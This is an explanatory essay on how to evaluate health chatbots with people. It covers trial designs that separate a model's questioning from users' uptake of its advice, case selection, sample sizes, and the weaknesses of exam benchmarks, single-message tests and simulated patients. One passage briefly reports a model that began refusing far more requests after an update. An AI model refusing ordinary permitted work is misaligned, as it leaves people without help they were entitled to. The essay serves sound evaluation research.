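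The second figure could still be due to chance, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. The idea is sensible, but it suits a radiologist who reads thousands of scans better than a person with one bad headache. If the person with the headache ignores the advice, goes to bed and wakes up well, he will conclude that ignoring it was fine. If the headache had a one in three chance of being something serious, he would draw that misleading conclusion two times out of three.

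### Who should decide

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people should choose an algorithm's forecasts over a person's when the algorithm forecasts better. They cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate. The skin-disease study supports their argument, though only for test questions. In 219 cases, exactly one of CORA and the physician was right, and in 171 of those it was CORA, so physicians would have done better if they had always followed its advice.

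Some systems already make medical decisions without a specialist reviewing each one on the spot. Sánchez describes one that checks people with diabetes for eye damage. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. But it is used for one narrow task, based on images, and the patient doesn't have to describe anything.

Opponents reply that the test scores leave out what people know. Goh and colleagues warn against treating GPT-4's 92% as a reason to let it diagnose without a doctor, because clinicians had already collected and summarised the facts. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same text, so the doctor can't contribute anything learned from meeting the patient. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), most randomised trials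 have used written cases or similarly structured tasks. Those trials therefore can't show how much a doctor's extra knowledge helps.

A model may also do worse in practice than its makers expect. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system, already in use, that scored 0.63 in an independent test on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who overestimate a model's accuracy will also undervalue having a human check its advice.

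An accuracy score can't determine which option best fits a patient's values. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lump that doctors happen to find in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, a scan for someone who dreads an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for someone who doesn't have long to live. This is a reason to ask patients what they want, which a model can also do, but it isn't evidence that a doctor who overrules the model will get their wishes right.

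The hardest claim to judge is that people must stay in charge to catch rare, serious errors. The evidence on whether they catch them is discouraging. Chanda's physicians ended up right in a third of the cases where CORA was wrong, and the radiologists in 20% to 46%. Practice with AI may make this worse. Sánchez reports that after doctors began routinely using AI in colonoscopies, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

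Catching a third of the errors may still be worthwhile if they are the most harmful ones. On the invented scale used earlier, a missed emergency counts as 100 and a needless hospital visit as 5. Suppose a model advises 1,000 people and makes 80 errors, of which 76 are needless visits and 4 are missed emergencies, for a total loss of 780. If users catch two of the missed emergencies but make 30 extra needless visits, accuracy falls from 92% to 89.2%, but the total loss also falls, to 730.

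The result reverses if just one of those users ignores correct advice to go to hospital, because the loss then rises to 830. Whether human control makes advice safer therefore depends on which way people override it. In the Oxford trial, participants tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed, with or without a chatbot. This is a reason to worry about leaving the final check to patients, although the participants were only playing patients and had nothing to lose.

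Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing a task so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three of their 106 experiments tried this with a division fixed in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. For the man with the headache, a sensible division would be for him to report how the pain began and for the model to judge how dangerous that is.

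## Designing a trial of people working with a model

Leaving the description to the man and the judgement to the model is sensible, but only a trial with people can show whether it works. Kulveit and colleagues recommend testing the model first alone, then with stand-ins for users, and then with real participants. Trials with real participants are slow and expensive, so the researchers would reserve them for systems close to release and for fields where nobody yet knows how well people and models do together.

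### Start from the decision

A health service and a developer need different comparisons, so a trial that suits one may be of little use to the other. The Oxford trial, for instance, compared people's choices of care with and without a chatbot but didn't measure where in the conversation good advice about care was lost.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials and a fill-in sentence for reporting the result. For a headache chatbot, the sentence might be: "Among UK adults without medical training who acted out one of 45 written cases, access to the chatbot changed the share choosing the right level of care by __ points, compared with their usual sources, during March." The sentence is also useful for planning, because researchers should be able to fill in everything except the number before they recruit anyone.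 They should also write down in advance how large the number must be to change the decision.

### Six conditions

Six conditions are enough to locate most of the loss:

| Condition | Who decides | What they have to go on | Needs participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model | The full written case | No |
| B | Model | Only the user's first message | No |
| C | Model | The finished conversation | No |
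| D | User | A conversation with the model | Yes |
| E | User | The model's answer to the full case | Yes |
| F | User | Their usual sources | Yes |

The researchers randomly assign people to D, E or F. B and C reuse the transcripts from D, so they need no new participants.

The useful information is in the differences. A − C estimates what elicitation lost, and C − D what uptake lost. Together they make up the whole gap between the model alone and the team:

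A − D = (A − C) + (C − D)

A − E is the loss when the model had every fact and the user only had to read its answer. D − F is the benefit over usual practice. C − B is what the conversation added after the first message.

To run C, the researchers ask the model after the conversation ends which level of care the user needs, without showing the user its reply. This reply may be clearer than anything the model wrote during the conversation. C − D therefore includes cases in which the model could have given the right advice but didn't, as well as cases in which it did and the user chose something else. To tell these apart, someone has to read the model's last few messages in the conversation.

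A − C also has two possible causes. The user may never have mentioned a fact, or the model may have lost track of facts given over several messages, as Laban and Hayashi found. To separate these, the researchers can rerun C by giving a fresh copy of the model a single message containing everything the user said. If the verdict improves, the user had already supplied the necessary facts.

A chatbot can answer the same case differently each time, so for condition E the researchers could store 20 answers per case, show each participant one at random, and calculate A from the same 20. Otherwise an unusually good or bad answer could distort A − E.

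The Oxford trial had conditions A, D and F, and Kopka's trial of result screens had A and E. Bean and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could still add B and C for Llama 3. Adding them for GPT-4o would be harder because OpenAI has phased it out. Running B and C in the same week as the conversations is safer.

### Reading one set of results

As an invented example, suppose a developer runs all six conditions and the number of right decisions per 100 is 80 in A, 55 in B, 62 in C, 50 in D, 70 in E and 45 in F.

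Elicitation lost 18 points (80 − 62) and uptake lost 12 (62 − 50). A complete account would have raised the model's accuracy 25 points above what it could reach from the first message, but the conversation raised it only 7. The developer should therefore work on the model's questions first. If users always followed the model's verdict, they would be right 62 times in 100. If the model had every fact and users followed it no better than they do in E, they would be right about 70 times. This last estimate may be slightly optimistic, because people in E read one tidy answer instead of a conversation.

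Because C and D come from the same conversations, the developer can also count how often they disagree:

| Per 100 conversations | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict right | 44 | 18 |
| Model's verdict wrong | 6 | 32 |

The 12-point loss in uptake is the difference between the 18 right verdicts that users didn't act on and the 6 wrong ones despite which they decided correctly. A design that made users more obedient would gain those 18 correct decisions but lose the 6 that depended on users rejecting the model's advice.

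With 400 people each in D and F, and one case per person, the margin of error is about 5 points for C − D and about 7 for D − F. The developer would know that uptake is a problem, but not whether the product helps, because the 5-point advantage over usual sources could be due to chance.

Other patterns would point to other repairs. These figures are also invented:

| Pattern | A | B | C | D | E | F | What to fix |
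|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large A − C | 80 | 55 | 62 | 50 | 70 | 45 | The questions |
| C below B | 80 | 70 | 58 | 50 | 70 | 45 | How the model keeps track; have it restate the facts before concluding |
| Large C − D and large A − E | 80 | 70 | 76 | 52 | 56 | 45 | The wording and order of the conclusion |
| Large C − D but small A − E | 80 | 70 | 76 | 55 | 75 | 45 | The conversation around the conclusion; end with one clear message |
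| Low A and small gaps | 52 | 48 | 50 | 47 | 49 | 45 | The model's own judgement |
| D close to F | 80 | 62 | 74 | 66 | 72 | 65 | Possibly the audience; these people already manage well |

Users do badly in the fifth pattern, so it is easy to mistake for a problem with them. The ChatGPT results in Kopka's result-screen trial came close to this pattern.

### Choosing the cases

Researchers often test symptom-assessment apps on a set of 45 cases that clinicians put together in 2015. A third of the cases are emergencies, a third are suitable for a doctor's appointment and a third are suitable for self-care. *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the RepVig study, compared this set with 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms to doctors. The researchers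 corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the posts unchanged.

The choice of cases changed which product looked best. The app from Drugs.com came first of 12 on the clinicians' cases but joint seventh on the patients' posts, while NHS 111 online went from eighth to joint first.

Average scores changed too, partly because the mix of cases was different. The published percentages imply that the 45 posts included only 2 emergencies, along with 30 cases that called for a doctor's appointment and 13 that called for self-care. The last column below shows the scores on the clinicians' cases reweighted to that mix.

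| Share right | Clinicians' cases | Patients' posts | Clinicians' cases, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Symptom-assessment apps | 48.9% | 67.8% | 52.0% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.6% | 67.0% |

Nearly all of the language models' improvement came from the mix of cases, because the models tended to recommend a doctor's appointment and most of the posts needed one. The apps did much better on the posts even after reweighting, although an app got credit if either of the two students entering the symptoms reached the right answer. Researchers should therefore report results for each level of care separately and choose a mix of cases that matches the people who will use the product. *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data* creates such a mix by grouping similar triage records, writing one case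 per group and weighting each case by the size of its group.

When a trial uses patients' posts as cases, participants can't answer the model's follow-up questions about anything the posts leave out. Kopka and colleagues rejected 46 of the 526 posts they screened because the posts contained too little information to judge. People who write such posts probably need good questions the most, but their posts can't serve as cases unless someone finds out the missing facts.

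In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) suggest interviewing the patients behind the cases and perhaps using AI to fill the remaining gaps. Researchers running a trial could put these extra facts on a sheet that participants consult only to answer the model's questions. This would be more realistic than a neat list of symptoms, which shows participants what matters before they type anything. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats, so both are worth trying in a pilot. After three small pilots, Bean and colleagues rewrote their cases to address the participant as "you".

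Published cases can also end up in a model's training data, so the researchers should keep their cases private until the trial ends and write new ones for the next trial.

### Acted cases or real problems

Using participants' own problems would show how people behave when their symptoms are real, but there would be no full written case to give the model in conditions A and E. A clinician would have to take a history and write it up. A clinician would also have to establish the right level of care, ideally on the same day.

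Recruiting in a waiting room makes both easier, but everyone there has already decided to seek care. The trial would miss people who stayed at home, including those who needed care, like the man who went to bed with a brain bleed, and those who were right not to seek it.

Researchers also have an ethical duty to intervene if a participant with a stiff neck and a sudden headache decides to sleep it off. They can still record the decision if they do so before anyone speaks to the participant and then act at once. Kopka and Feufel recommend starting with written cases, then testing the better tools with users, and running a clinical trial with real patients only if the results are still promising.

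### Whom to recruit, what to compare and how to pay

Skill with chatbots affects the result. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such trials. One expected complete novices to benefit little at first, but more after six months of practice. Researchers should therefore measure participants' experience with chatbots before assigning them to groups, and balance the groups on it. Training participants to write good prompts would be a mistake unless the product's users will get the same training.

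Deciding what the control group in condition F may use is harder, because search engines now show AI answers and about a third of US adults already use chatbots for health. If the trial tests whether a new product beats what people do today, participants in F should be free to use a chatbot. But their chatbot use would weaken the comparison in a trial of whether chatbots help at all. Paskov's interviewees suggested lending people restricted laptops, monitoring what they use, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people who broke the rules can admit it without losing their pay.

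*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that the interface be identical in every group except for the AI. That suits a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. It would defeat the purpose of condition F, where people use their usual sources, because those sources don't share the chatbot's interface.

The main analysis should keep participants in their assigned groups whatever they do, an approach called intention-to-treat. Dropping control participants who used a chatbot might remove the most worried or most resourceful people from the control group only.

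The effect of pay is less well understood. Bean and colleagues paid everyone the same amount. Kopka and colleagues paid $1 plus 2 cents for each right answer, so a perfect score on 20 cases earned another 40 cents. Neither study varied the pay, so we can't tell from them whether it made people more careful. A bonus for each right answer also penalises every mistake equally. To penalise missed emergencies more heavily, a trial could give each participant a £1 bonus, then deduct 5p for a needless hospital visit and the whole £1 for a missed emergency. These deductions match the 100-to-5 scale used earlier. Without the deduction for needless visits, participants would do best by choosing an ambulance every time.

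### What counts as right

Doctors often disagree about how urgent a case is. Revising each case until they agree, as in the Oxford trial, gives a clear answer but removes the ambiguity that leads people to consult a chatbot. Kopka and Feufel recommend two separate panels of physicians, which discuss any differences until they reach consensus. They also question whether a single correct answer should be the main outcome. It may matter more whether the advice was safe and suitable, and how it affected demand for care.

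Accepting a range of answers is fairer than accepting only one when reasonable doctors would disagree, for example between urgent primary care and the emergency department. But accepting two of five options raises the score from random guessing from 20% to 40% and leaves less room for the groups to differ. The researchers could score against the single answer for the main result and also report scores using the range, as long as they decide this before seeing the data.

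If the trial asks for possible conditions, the model and the user must list the same number. If a model's first suggestion is right in 60% of cases and its list of five includes a right answer in 90%, a user who names only one condition and always copies the first suggestion scores 60% against the model's 90%. The result would be a 30-point loss in uptake, even though the user followed the model's advice. Asking both for the single most likely condition, or both for three, removes the problem.

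The question should also be worded the same way for participants and for the model alone. Bean and colleagues asked participants about care and conditions together, but asked the models in separate prompts because the models were less likely to keep to the multiple-choice format when they got both questions at once.

Accuracy counts a missed brain bleed and a needless trip to hospital as equal errors. People will disagree about how much worse the first is, so it is more useful to publish the number of each error, and the weight at which the verdict would change, than a single weighted score. Suppose that, per 1,000 users, one chatbot leads to 10 missed emergencies and 100 needless visits, and another leads to 5 missed emergencies and 250 needless visits. The second has 5 fewer missed emergencies but 150 more needless visits, so it is better only if a missed emergency is more than 30 times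 as bad as a needless visit. If a missed emergency is weighted 100 and a needless visit 5, the ratio is only 20, and the first chatbot is better.

Missed emergencies are also rare in a realistic set of cases. A trial needs about 196 responses to emergency cases per group to detect a drop from 20% to 10% in the share of emergencies that users miss. If 2 cases in 45 are emergencies, as among the Reddit posts, it needs roughly 4,400 responses per group in total. A safety trial should therefore include a much larger share of emergencies than occurs in real life, and the overall score should be weighted to correct for this.

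### How many people and how many cases

Suppose that 44% of people choose the right level of care with their usual sources, and that a rise to 54% would justify offering the chatbot. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the trial's power), while accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent responses needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.10² ≈ 388

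where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

If each person works through two cases, their two answers are not independent, because someone careful will tend to get both right. With a correlation of 0.2 between the answers, the trial needs 20% more responses, or about 466 per group. Those responses come from only 233 people, which is still fewer than the trial would need with one case each. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups with one right-or-wrong answer per person, could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more.

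Chatbot use in the control group and a stricter significance threshold can each sharply increase the number of responses a trial needs. If 30% of the control group use an equally good chatbot, the expected difference shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the trial needs about 797 independent responses per group instead of 388. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about what AI does, which would require about 659 responses per group to detect the original 10-point difference. The stricter threshold makes sense for a result that may set policy for years, but it seems excessive for choosing between two wordings of the same advice, where a mistake does little harm and the developer can test again next month.

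More people cannot make up for too few cases. A chatbot may help a lot with gallstones and do harm with tinnitus, and a trial with ten cases has sampled only ten of the many problems people bring. Suppose that the chatbot's effect averages 10 points but varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the researchers measured its effect on each of ten cases perfectly, their average would have a standard error of 4.7 points (15/√10). The chance of detecting the effect, as a claim about cases in general, is then:

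| Number of cases | 466 responses per group | Unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 56% |
| 45 | 66% | 99% |
| 100 | 73% | Nearly 100% |

With ten cases, the trial's power cannot exceed 56%, no matter how many people take part. Spreading the same 466 responses over 45 cases gives more power, although each case then gets only about ten responses per group.

Bean and colleagues compared their groups as if all 600 responses in each were independent, though the responses covered only ten cases. The results are good evidence about those cases but weaker evidence about illness in general. The problem is more extreme in a study by Kopka and colleagues. They found that laypeople recognised emergencies more often in patients' posts than in clinicians' cases, and suggested that tools should concentrate on helping people recognise when they can stay at home. But the finding about emergencies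 rests on two posts, which are a poor guide to emergencies in general, however many people read them.

Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 cases, and say they chose that number because it is practical. *ChatBench* (2025) uses 396 questions and 7,336 conversations between users and two models, or about nine conversations per question for each model. Medical cases are harder to collect than questions with a known answer because they need panels of doctors, so few health trials will reach 396 cases.

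### When the model changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change while researchers are testing it. One of Paskov's interviewees saw a model begin to refuse far more requests after an update, with no way to return to the earlier version. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "version-drift confounding" for when an unannounced update between two rounds of data collection makes a difference between versions look like an effect of the experiment.

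The best protection against the model changing during the trial is a fixed version that the company promises to keep available, or a model that the researchers can download and run themselves. If neither is possible, they should run all the groups at the same time. An update may then affect earlier and later participants differently, but it won't favour one group because of when it ran. The trial still measures the effect of a product that changed partway through. The researchers can also give the model the same few cases every morning and look for a sudden change in its answers.

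Even if a trial uses a fixed version of a model, newer models will come out while it runs. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that four new frontier models came out during a single biology trial. By the time a trial is published, its model may be two generations old, so the differences between conditions matter as well as the score. A finding that users overlook advice in the fourth paragraph may still apply to newer models, but a finding that users were right 50% of the time probably won't.

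### Fixing the analysis and keeping the transcripts

The researchers should preregister the main outcome, the main comparison, the rules for excluding people and a method of analysis that accounts for differences between people and between cases. They should choose a single main outcome because the six conditions, several levels of care and two kinds of mistake allow dozens of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. Comparing kinds of people, such as novices and regular users, takes about four times as many participants as the main comparison.

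Bean and colleagues planned to have exactly 300 people in each group complete two cases, but dropped that rule after technical failures. They reported the change, so readers can judge whether it could have affected the result.

Several checklists cover what to report. *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the general standard for randomised trials, has 30 items and a new section on open science. An extension for AI, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items, including the purpose of the system and who is meant to use it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* also requires researchers to state which version of the system they used and whether it changed during the trial.

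A newer checklist called CHART covers studies of health advice from chatbots. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* lists some of its requirements, such as recording how the researchers developed their prompts and archiving the replies. The paper adds that the model behind a chatbot can change while the name stays the same, so "we used ChatGPT" doesn't identify which model was tested. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* cover design as well as reporting, but nobody has tested whether following them produces better trials.

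The transcripts are the most important data to keep. Researchers should save every message with its time, the exact model version, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, and each participant's final answer with the reason for it. Participants have to agree to this beforehand, and someone must remove personal details, since people acting out a case may mention their own health.

Good transcripts also remain partly useful for testing later models. Participants write their first message before seeing any reply, so researchers can give the same messages to a later model and repeat condition B. The transcripts are less useful for repeating condition C, because the rest of each conversation depends on the old model's questions.

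## What exam questions, single-message tests and simulated users can replace

The Oxford trial took eight weeks. Developers release new versions of their models too often to run a trial that long on each one, so they rely on tests that a model can finish in hours. Such a test can replace a trial only if its results predict what people using the model would decide.

The accuracy a test needs depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs a test that ranks them correctly, but a health service that wants to know how many emergencies its patients will miss needs a test that predicts the number accurately.

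### Exam questions

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted their own results. They used MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams, and took the 236 that mentioned a condition relevant to one of their ten cases. For each case, they compared each model's score on the related exam questions with the score of the people who had used that model on the case, which gave 30 pairs of scores across the three models.

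On the exam questions, the models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Their scores were higher than their users' in all 30 pairs for naming a relevant condition, and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

Exam scores were largely unrelated to users' scores, so a good exam result on a condition gave little reason to expect that users would do well on it. A developer therefore can't predict users' scores by subtracting a fixed amount from exam scores. Some of the mismatch is probably noise. The tinnitus case had only six questions, so a single answer moves its score by 17 points. More questions would reduce the noise, but each would still supply the facts and a short list of possible answers, so the exam would not test the user's description, the model's questions or the user's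 decision.

The comparison covered only three models, all with extensive medical knowledge, so it can't show whether exam scores rank models correctly. Exams are still useful for rejecting models, because one that fails questions about brain bleeds is unlikely to help the man with the headache.

### Simulated participants

Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o as a simulated user, playing the person seeking advice in every conversation. They told it to play someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It discussed each case ten times with each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations, and answered the same two questions as the human participants.

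| | Model alone | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | At most 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | At most 44.2% |

Simulated users did as well as the models alone at choosing the level of care, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have concluded that conversation didn't hurt performance on that task. Simulated users did do worse than the models alone at identifying conditions, but only by 34 points, compared with 60 for real users.

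The simulated users were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a case, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Running the same simulator ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people, so the 300 conversations contain little more information than 30 would.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which cases people would find hard. If it had predicted this perfectly, people would have scored ten points higher on any case where simulated users scored ten points higher, a slope of 1. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relation. Each slope comes from only ten cases, and the margins of error are as wide as 0.5 either way, but even the upper ends of those margins are below 1.

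GPT-4o may have simulated patients who were more capable than the human participants. Telling it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, which may have led it to mention important details, such as a headache coming on suddenly. It also processes every line of a reply, while some human participants missed the diagnosis. The researchers didn't test these explanations. They used one simulator with one set of instructions, so their result doesn't show that every simulator would fail, but it is a reason to check a simulator against people before trusting it.

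### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Another quick test sends the model a single message and scores the reply. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test in the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, and reported that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one that included measurements such as blood results and one that gave only symptoms and history. They sent each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might bias the reply, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

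Each message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information given and to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

The study produced 960 replies, but the 52% comes from 64 of them. Only four vignettes had D as the single right answer. They described two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 24 vignettes, the researchers accepted either D or C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours), so a reply of C couldn't count as a missed emergency. The table shows how many replies recommended less urgent care than D.

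| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The researchers added the last row after a journal reviewer questioned how few emergencies they had tested. Including that row lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), and leaving out asthma as well lowers it to 3% (5 of 160). None of these figures shows how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't choose the six conditions to represent the emergencies people bring to it. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants made the study look larger than it was, since most of the changes hardly affected the replies. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical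 Triage* (2026), gives the total of 960 interactions but doesn't mention that the main figure comes from four vignettes.

OpenAI objected to the single prompt, and its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism from a reviewer. They argued that 52% was probably a lower bound because their vignettes were complete and well organised, and patients who left things out were unlikely to get better advice.

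The study's results don't fit that argument well. ChatGPT Health missed 18 of 32 emergencies when it had measurements and 15 of 32 when it didn't. In the ketoacidosis case, all five misses happened when it had measurements, and several of the replies called the patient's normal potassium or stable vital signs reassuring. Someone at home would not have had a potassium result. A conversation can also add facts that a first message lacks.

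Several messages might have led to better advice, but Bower's statement of OpenAI's objection offered no evidence that they do. In the Oxford trial, people could send unlimited messages and still did worse than the models alone.

### Changing only the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the form of the question mattered. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, either in its original wording or rewritten to sound like a patient, with the same facts. The models answered either with a letter or in their own words, and two AI graders converted the free-text answers into letters.

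| Wording | Answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Models scored slightly worse in the most natural format, a patient's message with a free-text answer, than in the original test. This counts against the idea that they would have done better with more realistic messages. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had suggested this in an earlier version of their paper, after five models scored 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages on 17 new scenarios. They now say the evidence doesn't support the claim in general. However, the three-point difference in the new test is small, and their statistics treat results from the same vignette as if they were independent.

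The format mattered far more in the emergencies, where under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. The free-text answers that under-triaged all advised being seen soon, usually the same day. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they marked this as C. A physician who reviewed two such replies considered both safe.

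Part of the problem is that the scale has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", such as "today", which would suit these replies better. But no scale can measure what a patient would do with the advice. Someone with no ketone strips at home may follow the reply's advice to go straight to hospital, or may decide to wait.

Making models choose a lettered answer doesn't always raise their scores. In one asthma case from the earlier set of 17, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text replies. When they had to choose a letter, they chose the emergency department 0, 4 and 6 times out of 25. Researchers therefore can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

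Yet the format doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. The six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt for the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health had chosen C, a less urgent option, for the same prompt and for 12 of the other 15 variants. It may have used a weaker model, since the Mount Sinai team's log lists GPT-5 mini. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region.

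They compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's result on the same four messages, where it fell short on one (25%). This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because for the asthma case without measurements they happened to use the only one of the 16 variants that it got right.

Doctors may also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues say the patient's raised carbon dioxide level is a sign that breathing may soon fail. The physician who reviewed replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think emergency care was the only right answer, and the patient could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies, so the 52% figure depends heavily on who is right.

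Mount Sinai's 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users would get dangerous advice, though OpenAI's objection doesn't justify assuming that they wouldn't. The study is more convincing where it compares two versions of the same message. In borderline cases, 13% of replies shifted to another level of care when the message included a falsely reassuring or alarming remark, compared with 3% when it didn't. The study also found a fault that OpenAI should fix and doesn't need a trial with users to confirm. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included measurements.

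Comparing versions also shows which part of an average applies to ordinary users. In cases that needed no doctor, the over-triage rate averaged 65%, but it was 34% with measurements included and 95% without them. Few people have test results to type in, so the 95% rate is probably closer to what they would experience, although it comes from only four scenarios.

### Simulated patients and the questions models ask

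A single-message test can't show whether a model would use the answer to a question it asks. Testing that requires a reply, which researchers increasingly get from a simulated patient. These patients mostly answer questions while the model plays the doctor, whereas the simulated users in the Oxford study had to decide what to do.

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 adults. Twelve models asked these patients a limited number of questions, one at a time, and an AI evaluator took off marks for a list of common failures. The models scored 4.43 to 4.99 out of 5 for questioning skill, but only 2.08 to 3.02 for how much of the necessary information they covered.

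GPT-5.5 had the highest score for questioning, 4.99, and repeated itself in only about 1% of consultations, but it failed to ask about past illnesses in 93% of them. A developer who judged it by the quality of each question would have missed this. Nearly all the models also failed to follow up uncertain answers in 90% to 99% of consultations. If the man with the headache had written "it came on fairly fast, I think", most of them would probably have moved on to something else.

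The patients came from critical care, where past illnesses probably matter more than in a typical question to a chatbot. Because the models could ask only a limited number of questions, it may sometimes have been reasonable not to ask about past illnesses. Asking better questions would also solve only part of the problem. When Niu and colleagues kept only consultations in which the models had gathered enough information, diagnosis scores rose by 0.15 to 0.28 points out of 5.

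*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) varied how simulated patients behaved. Five models questioned the patients about 85 cases, each in 17 versions, making 7,225 conversations in total. With cooperative patients, the models diagnosed 79% of cases correctly on average. Accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points when patients held back facts and by 22.4 when they made up symptoms or details. Rambling answers did not lower accuracy, because they still included the facts.

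Luo and colleagues conclude that persistent questioning can recover facts that a patient withholds but can't make up for false statements. When simulated patients were both secretive and domineering, the two models that asked the most questions lost 10 and 12 points, and the two that asked the fewest lost 14 and 16. But a model that asked a middling number of questions lost only 6. The patients' instructions also partly guaranteed the result. In one case, the script told the patient to reveal hidden facts once the doctor had asked directly, explained why they mattered and offered reassurance, a rule that real patients don't follow.

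The choice of simulator also matters. Before the main test, Luo and colleagues had four models play an uncooperative patient and checked for nine behaviors the script required. Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine, while GPT-5.1 showed two and otherwise acted like a slightly reserved but helpful patient. With GPT-5.1 as the patient, every model playing the doctor would probably have looked better. But following the script perfectly doesn't make a simulator realistic, because nobody has shown that real patients behave that way.

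Simulated patients are therefore better evidence of what a model asks than of what a person would answer. Failing to ask how quickly a headache began is a fault in the model whether the patient is real or simulated. But when the model does ask, the simulator's answer is weak evidence of whether a real patient would understand the question or stay to answer it.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a simpler test, which they consider the most important one missing from this research. Researchers write the patient's answers in advance and supply each one only when the model asks for it. For the man with the headache, the answers might be that the pain peaked within a minute, that his neck is stiff and that he hasn't hit his head. Every version of a chatbot would then get the same patient, so any difference between their results would come from the chatbots. Researchers would have to decide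 whether "Was it sudden?" counts as asking how quickly the pain peaked, and what to do when a model asks about something the prepared answers don't cover.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

A simulator might do better if it were trained on real users' conversations instead of just given instructions. Chang and colleagues tried this in *ChatBench*, which uses questions from a general exam benchmark. They compared models alone, people alone and people with a model, and found that how accurately a model answered by itself didn't predict how accurately people answered with its help. Training a simulator on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of real users by more than 20 points on questions it hadn't seen.

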